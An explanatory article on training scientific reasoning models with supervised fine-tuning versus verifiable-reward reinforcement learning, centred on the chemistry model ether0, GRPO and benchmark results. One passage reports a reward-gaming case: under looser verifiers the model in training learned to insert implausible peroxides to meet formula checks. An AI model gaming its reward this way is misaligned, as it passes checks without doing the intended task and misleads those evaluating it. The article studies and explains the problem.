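# Verifiable rewards and worked solutions as ways to train scientific reasoning models

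## Two ways to train a model to reason

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Researchers call these steps a reasoning trace, and for a hard problem the trace can run to thousands of words. Most language models will produce a trace if prompted, but the steps are wrong too often for serious work in mathematics or science. Developers therefore add a round of training to improve their reasoning.

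Two methods dominate that round of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to produce the text of worked solutions, which are written steps from a question to its answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a question several times without being shown a solution. A program called a verifier scores each attempt, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Where no program can check the answer, as with a research plan, there is in effect a third method, in which another language model can grade the answer against a list of criteria called a rubric.

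Most of the early work used mathematics and code, where answers are short and a computer can check them. Science is harder because experts who can write good solutions are expensive, and a program that checks chemistry answers needs some chemical knowledge built in. A simple question might ask for a molecule with the formula C₄H₈O₂ (four carbon atoms, eight hydrogens and two oxygens). In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) included nearly 19,000 questions of this form in the training problems for ether0, a chemistry model.

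### Imitating a worked solution

The answer has to be in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. A worked solution might read:

> Four carbons in an open chain with only single bonds carry 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 hydrogens, and adding oxygens does not change that number. The formula has 8, two short, so the molecule has one double bond or one ring. Put a double bond between a carbon and an oxygen, and let the other oxygen link that carbon to a two-carbon group. This gives CH₃–C(=O)–O–CH₂–CH₃, ethyl acetate. Check: 4 carbons, 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 hydrogens, 2 oxygens. Answer: CCOC(C)=O

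SFT cuts this text into tokens, the word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes one at a time. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which Narayanan and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \log \pi(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of solutions, s is a solution in it, and π(s_t | s_{<t}) is the probability the model assigns to the solution's next token given all the previous ones. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training therefore mostly corrects the model where the solution differs from what it would have written.

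The loss does not depend on whether the answer is right. If the "=" were missing from the last line of the solution, the answer would be CCOC(C)O, which has ten hydrogens and is wrong, but the model would learn to copy it just as readily. The loss also gives no credit for other right answers. Butanoic acid, CCCC(=O)O, also has the formula C₄H₈O₂, but a model inclined to give that answer has to learn ethyl acetate instead. The advantage is that every token carries information. The solution includes the rule about ten hydrogens, and a model that could never have solved the problem alone can still learn from it.

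### Checking an attempt

A verifier for the same question needs no worked solution and, in this case, no stored answer. Narayanan and colleagues' verifier gives 0 to any response that does not mark off its reasoning and answer in the required format. Otherwise, it passes the answer to RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, which reads the SMILES string and checks whether its atom counts match the formula. Ethyl acetate, butanoic acid and the ring-shaped solvent 1,4-dioxane all pass.

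The program then checks whether the molecule is plausible. It cuts the molecule into its rings and into small neighbourhoods, each consisting of an atom and everything within two bonds of it, and looks up every piece in an index compiled from molecules that chemists have made. If any piece is missing from the index, the reward is 0.

The team added that index because looser checks had failed. When they used hand-written rules, machine-learning models or a standard drug-likeness score instead, the model in training learned to insert peroxides, pairs of bonded oxygen atoms, to reach the required oxygen count. For C₄H₈O₂, such an answer would be C1CCOOC1, which matches the formula but which a chemist would consider a poor proposal. Rewarding a wrong answer in this way is called a false acceptance. The stricter index can instead cause a false rejection, in which the verifier rejects a right answer.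 If one of a molecule's rings is missing from the source data, the molecule scores 0 even if chemists could make it. Narayanan and colleagues call their check relatively conservative, and it rejected many answers during training on this task.

Other questions need an answer key, a stored correct answer to compare with. If the question asks for the main product of a reaction, the verifier needs the correct product stored. CC(=O)OCC and CCOC(C)=O are two spellings of ethyl acetate, so a plain text match would mark one of them wrong. Narayanan and colleagues convert both strings to a standard spelling before comparing them.

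### From scores to training: GRPO

A score of 1 or 0 gives the model no text to copy, so RLVR needs a rule for turning scores into changes in the model's parameters. The usual rule is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

1. The model writes a group of G attempts at one question. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
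2. The verifier scores them, which gives rewards r₁, …, r_G.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage, its distance from the group's average reward measured in standard deviations.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, the advantage of attempt i is

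$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the C₄H₈O₂ question and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. A rarer success gets a larger advantage, so a single correct attempt out of eight would get +2.65, while a single wrong attempt out of eight would get −2.65.

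When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to learning except a small term that keeps the model near its starting point. Narayanan and colleagues found that such groups made up as much as 90% of a batch. RLVR doesn't help a model with a problem it never solves. This is the main reason developers often begin with a warm-up round of SFT to bring the success rate above zero.

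Comparing attempts with one another also saves computation. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this requires more attempts per question, because an attempt's value depends entirely on the others in its group. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 attempts for each question, while the ether0 runs used four or six.

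The full objective adds two brakes:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term, weighted by β, is a penalty that grows as the model π_θ drifts away from a reference copy, π_ref. (Some versions compute the ratio for each token separately.)

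All the tokens of an attempt share one advantage. If a trace miscounts the hydrogens but still reaches ethyl acetate, training reinforces the miscount along with the answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* when they labelled solutions by their final answers alone, because some solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning. A check on final answers doesn't protect against this fault or against false acceptances, in which the answer itself is wrong.

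Shao and colleagues showed that both training methods change the model by raising or lowering the log-probability of tokens, each with some weight. SFT uses text from outside the model and always gives it a weight of 1, whereas GRPO uses text from the model being trained, with a weight that depends on the reward and can be negative. RLVR can therefore directly teach a model to stop doing something it does, while SFT can only do this indirectly, by training it on examples of other behavior.

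### What goes into the training set, and who wrote it

Each training item for SFT is a question with a full solution. For RLVR, it is a question with an answer key or a checking program. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) represent an SFT item as a question, rationale and answer, and an RLVR item as a question and answer. The rationale is the expensive part if people have to write it; Pang and colleagues call high-quality annotation at scale "prohibitively expensive".

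"Supervised fine-tuning" covers training on human-written solutions and distillation, in which the model imitates solutions that another model wrote. Most recent results under the supervised label come from distillation. OpenThoughts is one example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of reasoning chains in mathematics, science and coding, distilled from advanced models.

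The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, generated such text for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company took a version of the model already trained with reinforcement learning, sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. Nearly all of them are in mathematics and code, and only about 10,000 are in science and engineering.

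A verifier has therefore already helped shape solutions like these before another model learns to imitate them. If SFT on R1's traces beats RLVR on a small model, that gives little evidence about the value of human teaching, because the SFT model is imitating the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Training data can also mix human and model work. For R1's warm-up data, human annotators rewrote some of an earlier model's traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote many more using those as examples, and people then checked the results.

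### One attempt or many

Papers on both methods report results as pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, or as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is. The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

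The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues found that this method consistently underestimates the true pass@k.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on the same human-written solutions for up to 100 passes. Its accuracy on a single guess rose fairly steadily, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply, because the model had grown overconfident and its guesses had become too alike. A gain in pass@1 alone can therefore mean that a model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without becoming able to solve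 new ones. Pass@k can also be misleading on multiple-choice questions, which are common in science benchmarks, because random guessing among four options achieves a pass@4 of 0.68.

### From school arithmetic to DeepSeek-R1

The landmark dataset for the human-written approach is GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021. It contains 8,500 school mathematics problems, with solutions in plain language by the people who wrote the problems. A six-billion-parameter model trained on the written steps solved 20.6% of the test problems, against 5.2% when trained to give only the final number. But imitation improved slowly with scale, and the team roughly extrapolated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%. The team also trained a "verifier" model to pick the best of 100 finished solutions, but did not use it to train the model that wrote them. A year later, *STaR*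 (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced most of the human-written solutions with ones the model generated. Starting from about ten examples, the model attempted thousands of questions with known answers, was fine-tuned on the solutions that ended correctly, and repeated the process. It scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, level with a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. Because the model learned nothing from failed attempts, it stopped improving once the remaining problems were all too hard, so the team gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write a justification. Zelikman and colleagues noted that their procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

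Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024). They took the standard recipe for training on human preferences and replaced its learned reward model with a function that checks the answer. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with answer keys and half instructions with a program to test compliance. Shao and colleagues had already used GRPO, but with a learned reward model. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI combined GRPO with rule-based rewards on a large scale. Its experimental model R1-Zero went straight from general pre-training to reinforcement learning, without worked solutions. It made 16 attempts per question and was rewarded only for correctness and format. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it also did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.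 However, its traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so for R1 itself the company went back to worked solutions, using a few thousand before the first round of reinforcement learning and the 600,000 model-written ones before the second.

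## The case for verifiable rewards

DeepSeek showed that a language model could get much better at mathematics through training in which a program did little more than mark its answers. Researchers who want to train scientific models the same way argue that this was possible because the answers are easier to check than to find, and that the same is true of many scientific problems. Narayanan and colleagues, who built the ether0 model at FutureHouse, use solubility as their example. Chemists can measure how well a given molecule dissolves, but designing a molecule that dissolves to a required degree can be very hard.

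### Easy to check, hard to find

An inverse problem is the task of finding something that would produce a desired result. *SciDesignBench* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It treats a scientific process as a function F that takes a design a and returns an outcome F(a). Computing F is often routine. For example, a simulator takes about 25 milliseconds to calculate the drug concentrations in the blood that result from a dosing schedule. Finding a design that achieves a target g is harder, because many designs can lead to the same outcome, small changes can spoil a good design, and there are too many possibilities to try them all.

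Since the simulator can score any design, it can also serve as a verifier. Van Dijk and Vrkic define the reward as

$$r(a \mid g) = -d(F(a), g) + \lambda_1\,\text{feasibility}(a) + \lambda_2\,\text{parsimony}(a)$$

where d is the distance between the outcome and the target. The other two terms are optional bonuses for designs that are valid and simple.

A reward like this can distinguish a near miss from a bad one. Suppose a schedule must bring the peak concentration within 30% of a target, and four attempts miss by 90%, 60%, 50% and 40%. With a reward of 1 or 0, all four score 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from them. If the reward is minus the relative error, the mean is −0.6, the standard deviation is 0.187, and the advantages are −1.60, 0, +0.53 and +1.07. Training then favours the closest schedule, even though none is within 30%.

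*SciDesignBench* presents 520 inverse problems in 14 fields, each with its own simulator. They include finding an RNA sequence that folds into a given shape and an optical coating with a given reflectance. Van Dijk and Vrkic tested seven large commercial models on them. The models usually wrote designs in the correct format but missed the targets, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 29.0% of the time across the ten fields that all seven attempted. The models did much better when they could see the simulator's output and revise their designs. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 23.8% on a single try to 76.0% after up to 20 rounds.

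That kind of search costs up to 20 simulator runs for every new problem. Van Dijk and Vrkic argue that it is better to pay for the simulator during training, so that the model can later propose a good design at the first try. They tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which they trained with SFT and then with GRPO:

| Task | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a molecule to meet new property targets | 30% | 41% |
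| Designing a dosing schedule | 24% | 36% |
| Editing a molecule to bind better to a protein | 42% | 59% |

On the first task, the small model narrowly beat the best commercial model, which scored 40%, but it did not do so on the other two. The first two GRPO scores come from steps 700 and 600 of 800-step runs, so they may be slightly inflated if the team picked those steps by their test results. The hardest protein-binding tasks stayed at 0% throughout, even though the reward gave partial credit for better binding.

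Van Dijk and Vrkic found the recipe most effective when the simulator is reliable and runs in seconds or less, the design can be written as structured text, and there are many different goals to train on. They do not claim that it works in all 14 fields.

### No solutions to write and no teacher to copy

A verifier also saves the labour of writing solutions. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* describes Sim2Reason, the project that saves the most of this labour. Its software simulates virtual scenes with sliding blocks, pulleys and collisions, and turns the recorded forces and velocities into questions. In one type of question, the model must find the mass that would produce a given trajectory. The simulator used that mass to compute the trajectory, so it can supply the answer without having to solve the inverse problem. The software can generate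 an unlimited number of such problems.

Van Dijk and Vrkic didn't need human solutions even for their warm-up. For the molecule-editing task, a program changed molecules at random and kept those that met the targets in the simulator. The team then paired each of the 6,428 successes with machine-written reasoning.

A verifier can also reward every right answer to a question that has many, as in the C₄H₈O₂ example. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) makes this case for drug design, where the goal is often to meet a threshold that a program can check. A request might be for any molecule with a drug-likeness score of at least 0.9, or with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a known compound. Narayanan and colleagues add that a model can't memorise the answer to a question that has many, so it can train on such questions for longer without overfitting.

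The most ambitious argument is that imitation limits a model to what its teacher can do. When Narayanan and colleagues gave ether0's training questions to DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open reasoning models at the time, it answered fewer than 1% correctly on many of the tasks, which left hardly any correct solutions for a student model to copy. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, makes the general claim in a slide from *Training reasoning models and agents for drug discovery* (2026), where he writes that reinforcement learning "expands capabilities beyond what supervised data can teach".

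The start-up Periodic Labs applies the same reasoning to frontier research, where there is no teacher. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the company thinks that existing training methods teach a model what people have already written down, but that the most valuable facts in frontier science are unwritten because nobody has run the experiments. The company therefore wants to use laboratory results as the reward, and describes nature as its training environment.

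### How FutureHouse trained ether0

ether0, released in June 2025, is the most fully documented attempt to act on these arguments in one science. It started as Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters, and had no additional pre-training on chemistry. Every answer it gives is a molecule or a reaction.

The preprint counts 640,730 training problems, the figure used here. The abstract that Narayanan and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives 577,790. Most of the difference comes from one task, with 54,148 problems, in which the model turns a description of a molecule into its structure. The preprint includes that task, but a list in White's 2026 slides that totals 577,790 leaves it out.

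Training alternated between SFT and GRPO, in four stages.

For the warm-up before reinforcement learning, the team had DeepSeek-R1 answer a subset of the problems and kept 14,021 of its reasoning traces. Each trace had to end in a valid chemical string and pass a language model's check that the reasoning was relevant, but the answer did not have to be right. R1 failed so often that keeping only correct answers would have left almost no traces for some tasks. The warm-up was meant to get the model used to reasoning about molecules and answering in SMILES, and earlier work had suggested that even inaccurate traces could do that. Long traces slowed the later reinforcement learning without improving accuracy, so the team had the Mistral model shorten them first.

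Next, Narayanan and colleagues used GRPO to train separate copies of the model, called specialists, each on one task or a few related ones. For example, one specialist trained on all the multiple-choice questions, and another on three tasks involving molecular formulas. The preprint's text mentions seven specialists, but its table of training settings lists eight runs. Separate training let the team tune the settings for each task, which worked better than scheduling easy and hard tasks within a single run.

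A group of attempts at a problem is uninformative if they all score the same. To get fewer of these groups, the team kept a pool of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it. In a test on reaction prediction, the share of informative groups stayed above 40% with the pool but fell to nearly 20% without it. Accuracy on held-out questions also rose faster with the pool.

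To combine the specialists, the team collected correct responses from throughout their training runs. It dropped those with garbled or foreign-language reasoning or with undesirable chemical groups in the answer, and kept at most two per problem, which left 186,010 responses. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on these and the original warm-up traces produced a single model that could do every task, although it was worse than the specialists at some, including changing a molecule's solubility.

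**Generalist training.** A last round of GRPO on all the tasks together recovered those losses, and the final model matched or exceeded each specialist. The round ran for 434 steps, with 768 questions per step and four attempts at each, or about 1.3 million attempts in all. It used 384 Nvidia H100 processors for four days. White's slides describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as needing "small data, small compute", which is true compared with pre-training but not by the standards of most university laboratories.

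For three-quarters of the questions in this round, the team used versions reworded by another language model, sometimes with irrelevant details added, so that ether0 would not depend on fixed phrasings.

ether0 is therefore not an example of RLVR replacing worked solutions. Two of its four stages are SFT. But no chemist wrote any of the solutions, and the 186,010 traces in the merging stage came from models that had already learned from a verifier.

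### Open answers and multiple choice

Narayanan and colleagues tested ether0 on held-out questions against general-purpose models such as Claude and OpenAI's o1, and against the chemistry models ChemDFM and TxGemma. They also hired four people: two with doctorates in organic chemistry, one with a doctorate in chemical engineering and one doctoral candidate in organic chemistry. Each received 200 questions and was paid $10 per question. The four could use software to draw molecules but could not look anything up.

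ether0 had the highest accuracy in every category of open-answer task, where the model has to write out a structure or reaction. It was only competitive on multiple-choice questions, answering 50.1% correctly against 52.2% for o1. These questions covered properties that no program predicts accurately, such as smell, toxicity and whether a molecule crosses from the blood into the brain. When the question included one labelled example, made from one of the wrong options, ether0 improved and passed all the general models tested. Most of those models stayed level or got slightly worse.

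This pattern fits the inverse-problem argument, since the model did best where it had to construct something that a program could check. Narayanan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many open questions have more than one right answer, which leaves room to explore, and open questions also far outnumber multiple-choice ones, which make up fewer than 16,000 of the 640,730 problems. The results can't separate the two explanations, but room to explore can't fully explain the pattern, because ether0 also led on predicting the product of a reaction and on converting a systematic chemical name into a structure, tasks that each have a single right answer.

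ether0's margins over the other models probably overstate the difference in chemical ability. The test used the same kinds of question as ether0's training and, for several design tasks, the same index of known rings and fragments. Over many thousands of attempts, ether0 had learned which molecules would pass a check against that index. A general model or a chemist who proposed a sensible molecule with an unlisted ring would have scored 0.

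The comparison with humans left out questions that the contractors flagged as impossible without tools. Chemists also normally have tools and databases, so the result is weak evidence of how ether0 would compare with a chemist at work. The competing models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and general models have improved a great deal since then.

### The reaction-prediction comparison

The evidence that supporters cite for data efficiency comes from one task, predicting the main product of a chemical reaction. Narayanan and colleagues compared ether0 with the Molecular Transformer, a specialised neural network that earlier researchers had trained for this purpose:

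| Model | Training reactions | Accuracy on ether0's test set |
|---|---|---|
| ether0 | 46,000 | 70% |
| Molecular Transformer, as published | about 480,000 | 64.1% |
| Molecular Transformer, retrained on ether0's data | about 60,000 | under 30% |

ether0 passed 30% after seeing only a tenth of its training reactions.

This comparison doesn't show that RLVR needs ten times less data than supervised learning, because the two models differ in much more than the training method. The Molecular Transformer started from random parameters and had to learn everything, including how to write a valid SMILES string, from the reactions it was given. ether0 started from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, including chemistry, and then had a warm-up on R1's traces. FutureHouse was counting on this head start. In *ether0*, the announcement of the model, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues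 (2025) hypothesize that language models already hold so much latent knowledge of chemistry that a small amount of reinforcement learning could quickly make it usable.

The published Molecular Transformer also had a disadvantage in the test. It was trained on a collection of reactions from US patents, while the test reactions came from a different database, which also supplied ether0's training reactions. Narayanan and colleagues had removed reactions from that database that overlapped with the patent collection.

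Isolating the effect of RLVR would require fine-tuning the same Mistral model on the same 46,000 reactions, with their correct products or with worked solutions, and comparing the result with GRPO. The comparison with the Molecular Transformer doesn't isolate that effect, but it does show that a pretrained language model can be competitive with a dedicated chemistry network when there are only tens of thousands of examples. This is useful to know in fields where data are scarce, whichever training method is used.

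### Learning from zero

A task with no teacher examples for the SFT stage tests more directly whether RLVR can go beyond its teacher. Narayanan and colleagues describe one such task in their announcement. The model's accuracy stayed at 0% for about 100 training steps, until it happened to get a few answers right and began to improve. The preprint describes what seems to be the same run, an early experiment on retrosynthesis, in which the model must propose a one-step reaction that makes a given molecule from purchasable chemicals.

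GRPO learns almost nothing from groups in which every attempt fails, so the first success had to come by chance. FutureHouse's later retrosynthesis specialist made 384 attempts per step, or 38,400 in 100 steps. A model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would appear to score 0% on any ordinary test, but over those 100 steps it would produce about four successes for GRPO to learn from.

So the run shows that a model can acquire a skill without seeing any examples of it. The model may have had some of the skill at the start, since some attempt had to succeed before training could reinforce it. Narayanan and colleagues still gave ether0 a warm-up later, to speed up learning. The model also learned a task they call completely novel, with no counterpart in the pre-training text. The task is to produce a molecule with a certain formula and certain functional groups, the small clusters of atoms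 that determine how a molecule reacts.

A separate experiment tested whether the reasoning itself was useful. The team removed the reasoning from the 186,010 distilled traces, leaving only questions and answers, and trained a second model on them with otherwise identical settings. The model that reasoned did better on most tasks. Reasoning helped a lot when the model had to build a molecule from a formula or a list of functional groups. In those tasks, the traces also grew longer during training and included more checking and backtracking. Reasoning had no clear benefit when the task was to change a molecule's solubility or complete a partial SMILES string.

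The gain on reaction prediction was modest, which suggests that ether0's advantage over the Molecular Transformer on that task came mostly from what the language model had already learned rather than from step-by-step reasoning.

### What ether0 lost and never had

ether0's skills are narrow. Nearly all its training used the SMILES strings of organic molecules, and Narayanan and colleagues don't expect it to do well in inorganic chemistry, for example at generating crystal structures. It takes no account of a molecule's three-dimensional shape. It is weak at recalling facts such as the common names of compounds or obscure types of reaction, and it does poorly on ChemBench, a standard test of chemical knowledge. The verifiers rewarded correct structures, so training gave the model little reason to get better at anything else.

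Training also left ether0 unable to hold a conversation or follow general instructions, both of which the Mistral model could do before. The Mistral model could also call external software tools, but the team didn't include this in ether0's training, even though chemists who design molecules rely heavily on such tools. As training went on, ether0's reasoning became stranger, with invented words and a mixture of languages.

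An earlier version of the preprint describes a further round of training for safety, after which ether0 refused 80% of unsafe requests, such as questions about chemical weapons. Narayanan and colleagues wrote synthetic refusals with reasoning, added one to each group of attempts at an unsafe question, and gave it a reward of 1, so the model did not have to come up with a refusal by itself. Although the procedure was formally GRPO, the model learned from worked examples.

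### Scientific rewards in 2026

Edison Scientific, which spun out of FutureHouse, still listed ether0 as its only released model on its Edison Labs page in June 2026. Other groups have continued to use similar recipes, which also tend to begin with SFT. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes MolReasoner, a chemistry model trained first on reasoning written by GPT-4 and then with GRPO. Its reward combined checks on the logic of the reasoning, the format and correctness of the answer, and the chemistry.

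*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which separate networks process scientific data and pass the results to a language model. After initial supervised training, GRPO changes only the layers that connect these networks to the language model, so the model learns to use scientific evidence better while its language component stays fixed. Each task has its own verifier. Classification answers are right or wrong, lists of sites on a molecule are scored by their overlap with the correct list, and numerical answers are scored by their error. Some of these rewards compare the answer with scientific labels, but others only measure whether the model has correctly used a prediction it received as input, so they can rise even if the prediction is wrong.

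Several of the newer projects have moved away from rewards of 1 or 0. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, points out that many scientific goals are a matter of degree, since a material can always conduct better and a numerical method can always have a smaller error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use continuous rewards to train models that write programs for solving partial differential equations, which underlie much of physics and engineering.

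Supporters disagree about where the rewards should come from. Van Dijk and Vrkic call existing scientific simulators a vast and largely untapped source of training environments, but acknowledge that their own simulators are simplified and that results may not carry over to more accurate ones. White is much more sceptical. In *Automating Science*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he calls two of the main methods for simulating molecules and materials overrated and says they "don't model the world correctly". A model trained against a poor simulator would learn the simulator's mistakes.

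Periodic Labs uses real experiments instead of a simulator. This avoids the simulator's errors, but it is slower, and van Dijk and Vrkic list speed as one of the conditions for success. The final round of ether0's training needed 1.3 million scored attempts, far more than a laboratory could test one by one.

Some scientific work can't be checked with a simulator or a simple experiment. White told Latent Space that FutureHouse had tried training on people's ratings of scientific hypotheses, but it didn't work. The raters responded to tone and specific facts, and gave too little thought to how much the world would change if the hypothesis were true. Edison now uses GRPO to train agents, models that carry out research tasks in several steps with software tools. *Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes 250 training tasks in biological data analysis,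 each with a hypothesis, a dataset and a rubric. The rubric awards one or two points for each intermediate result and five for correctly supporting or rejecting the hypothesis. Biologists with doctoral-level training in data analysis built some of the tasks from scratch and wrote out the full analysis for each of those.

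## The case for worked solutions

Most scientific models trained with verifiable rewards, including ether0, started with supervised fine-tuning. People who favour worked solutions think this makes sense because a model learns very little from a score at the end of an attempt, and nothing if the problem is hard enough.

### How much one example teaches

In SFT the model gets a correction at every token. In RLVR it may write tens of thousands of tokens to earn a single score. The essay *bits per sample* expresses the cost as a product:

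$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Reinforcement learning does worse on both factors because each attempt takes a lot of computation and usually yields little information.

A token supplies more information when the model gave it a lower probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 supplies 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 supplies 6.6 bits. If a model gave equal probability to every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary, each token would supply about 17 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates that ordinary training text supplies about 3 bits per token. At even a tenth of that rate, a 150-token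 solution to the C₄H₈O₂ question would supply 45 bits.

A score of 1 or 0 can't supply more than one bit on average, however long the attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail score gives an average of one bit of information per attempt only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% the average is 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% it is 0.011, because the model nearly always fails and another failure adds little information. The score is therefore least informative on the problems where the model has the most to learn.

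A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tests the argument on a very simple task, memorising a random number between 1 and N. When N = 1,000, a learner shown the number immediately gets all the information it needs, about 10 bits, while a learner told only whether each guess is right needs about 500 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. The post reports the gap that the theory predicts across 60 small training runs.

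Memorising a number is a favourable case for supervised learning, because every bit of the target matters. Many of the bits in a worked solution concern its wording. A model that learns to write "Check:" instead of "To verify this" has absorbed information without learning any chemistry, whereas the one bit in a reward is always about whether the answer passed. Rewards can also carry more than one bit if they measure distance from a target, as van Dijk and Vrkic's do. Reinforcement learning also plainly works. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that its author accepted the argument for a long time and so found reinforcement learning's successes "pretty mysterious". Counting bits gives a reason to expect RLVR to be slow, but it can't show which method produces the better model.

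### Questions the model never gets right

The argument for worked solutions is strongest where the model's success rate is zero. ether0 once trained for about 100 steps before a lucky first success, but such luck is less likely when the answer is a long program that has to be right throughout.

Cai and colleagues faced this problem when training models to write programs that solve partial differential equations. One mishandled boundary or a time step that is too long can ruin a solution. Before training, the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had a pass@1 of 0 on the study's eight families of equations, and the 14-billion version had 0.06. Only 6% of the smallest model's programs ran and returned finite numbers in the right shape, and the verifier gives the rest a reward of 0.

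The team therefore compiled a "solver bank" of working programs for 71 standard numerical schemes and fine-tuned the models on it. Reinforcement learning then brought pass@1 to 0.63, 0.68 and 0.89 for the three model sizes. Fine-tuning on the solver bank enabled the models to earn rewards, but they also learned from the reinforcement learning that followed. On ten equations that appeared in neither stage, the seven-billion-parameter model's pass@8 was 0.28 after fine-tuning and 0.57 after reinforcement learning. For the heat equation, it rose from 0 to 1.

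Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, looked for the point at which solutions become more useful than rewards. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with GRPO, for 120 steps each, on the same collection of mathematics problems. They then sorted 1,000 held-out questions by how often the original model solved them in eight tries. GRPO did better on questions the original model had solved at least three times, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. But SFT, unlike GRPO, also made the model fail some questions it could previously answer.

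### What the reward leaves out

A solution also shows how to present a result and which conventions to follow, and a verifier may check neither. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a chemical example in *One Policy Is Enough*, where they trained small models to answer questions with software tools. To find a molecular weight, for instance, a model might look up a compound's database number with one tool and pass it to another.

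Each question came with a reference chain of two to six tool calls. For SFT, the team turned 1,394 of these chains into worked solutions, with brief reasoning before each call and a full-sentence answer at the end. For reinforcement learning, a program scored each attempt by how closely its calls matched the chain. The table gives each model's F1 score for tool calls, which falls if the model omits necessary calls or makes unnecessary ones. It also gives the percentage of 200 final answers that a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, marked correct.

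| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 / 54.0% | 51.3 / 24.5% | 80.2 / 53.0% |
| SFT only | 93.5 / 65.5% | 94.8 / 69.5% | 93.4 / 65.5% |
| RL only | 92.1 / 60.0% | 94.5 / 62.5% | 84.5 / 57.0% |
| SFT, then RL | 95.8 / 68.5% | 95.9 / 64.0% | 95.7 / 68.0% |

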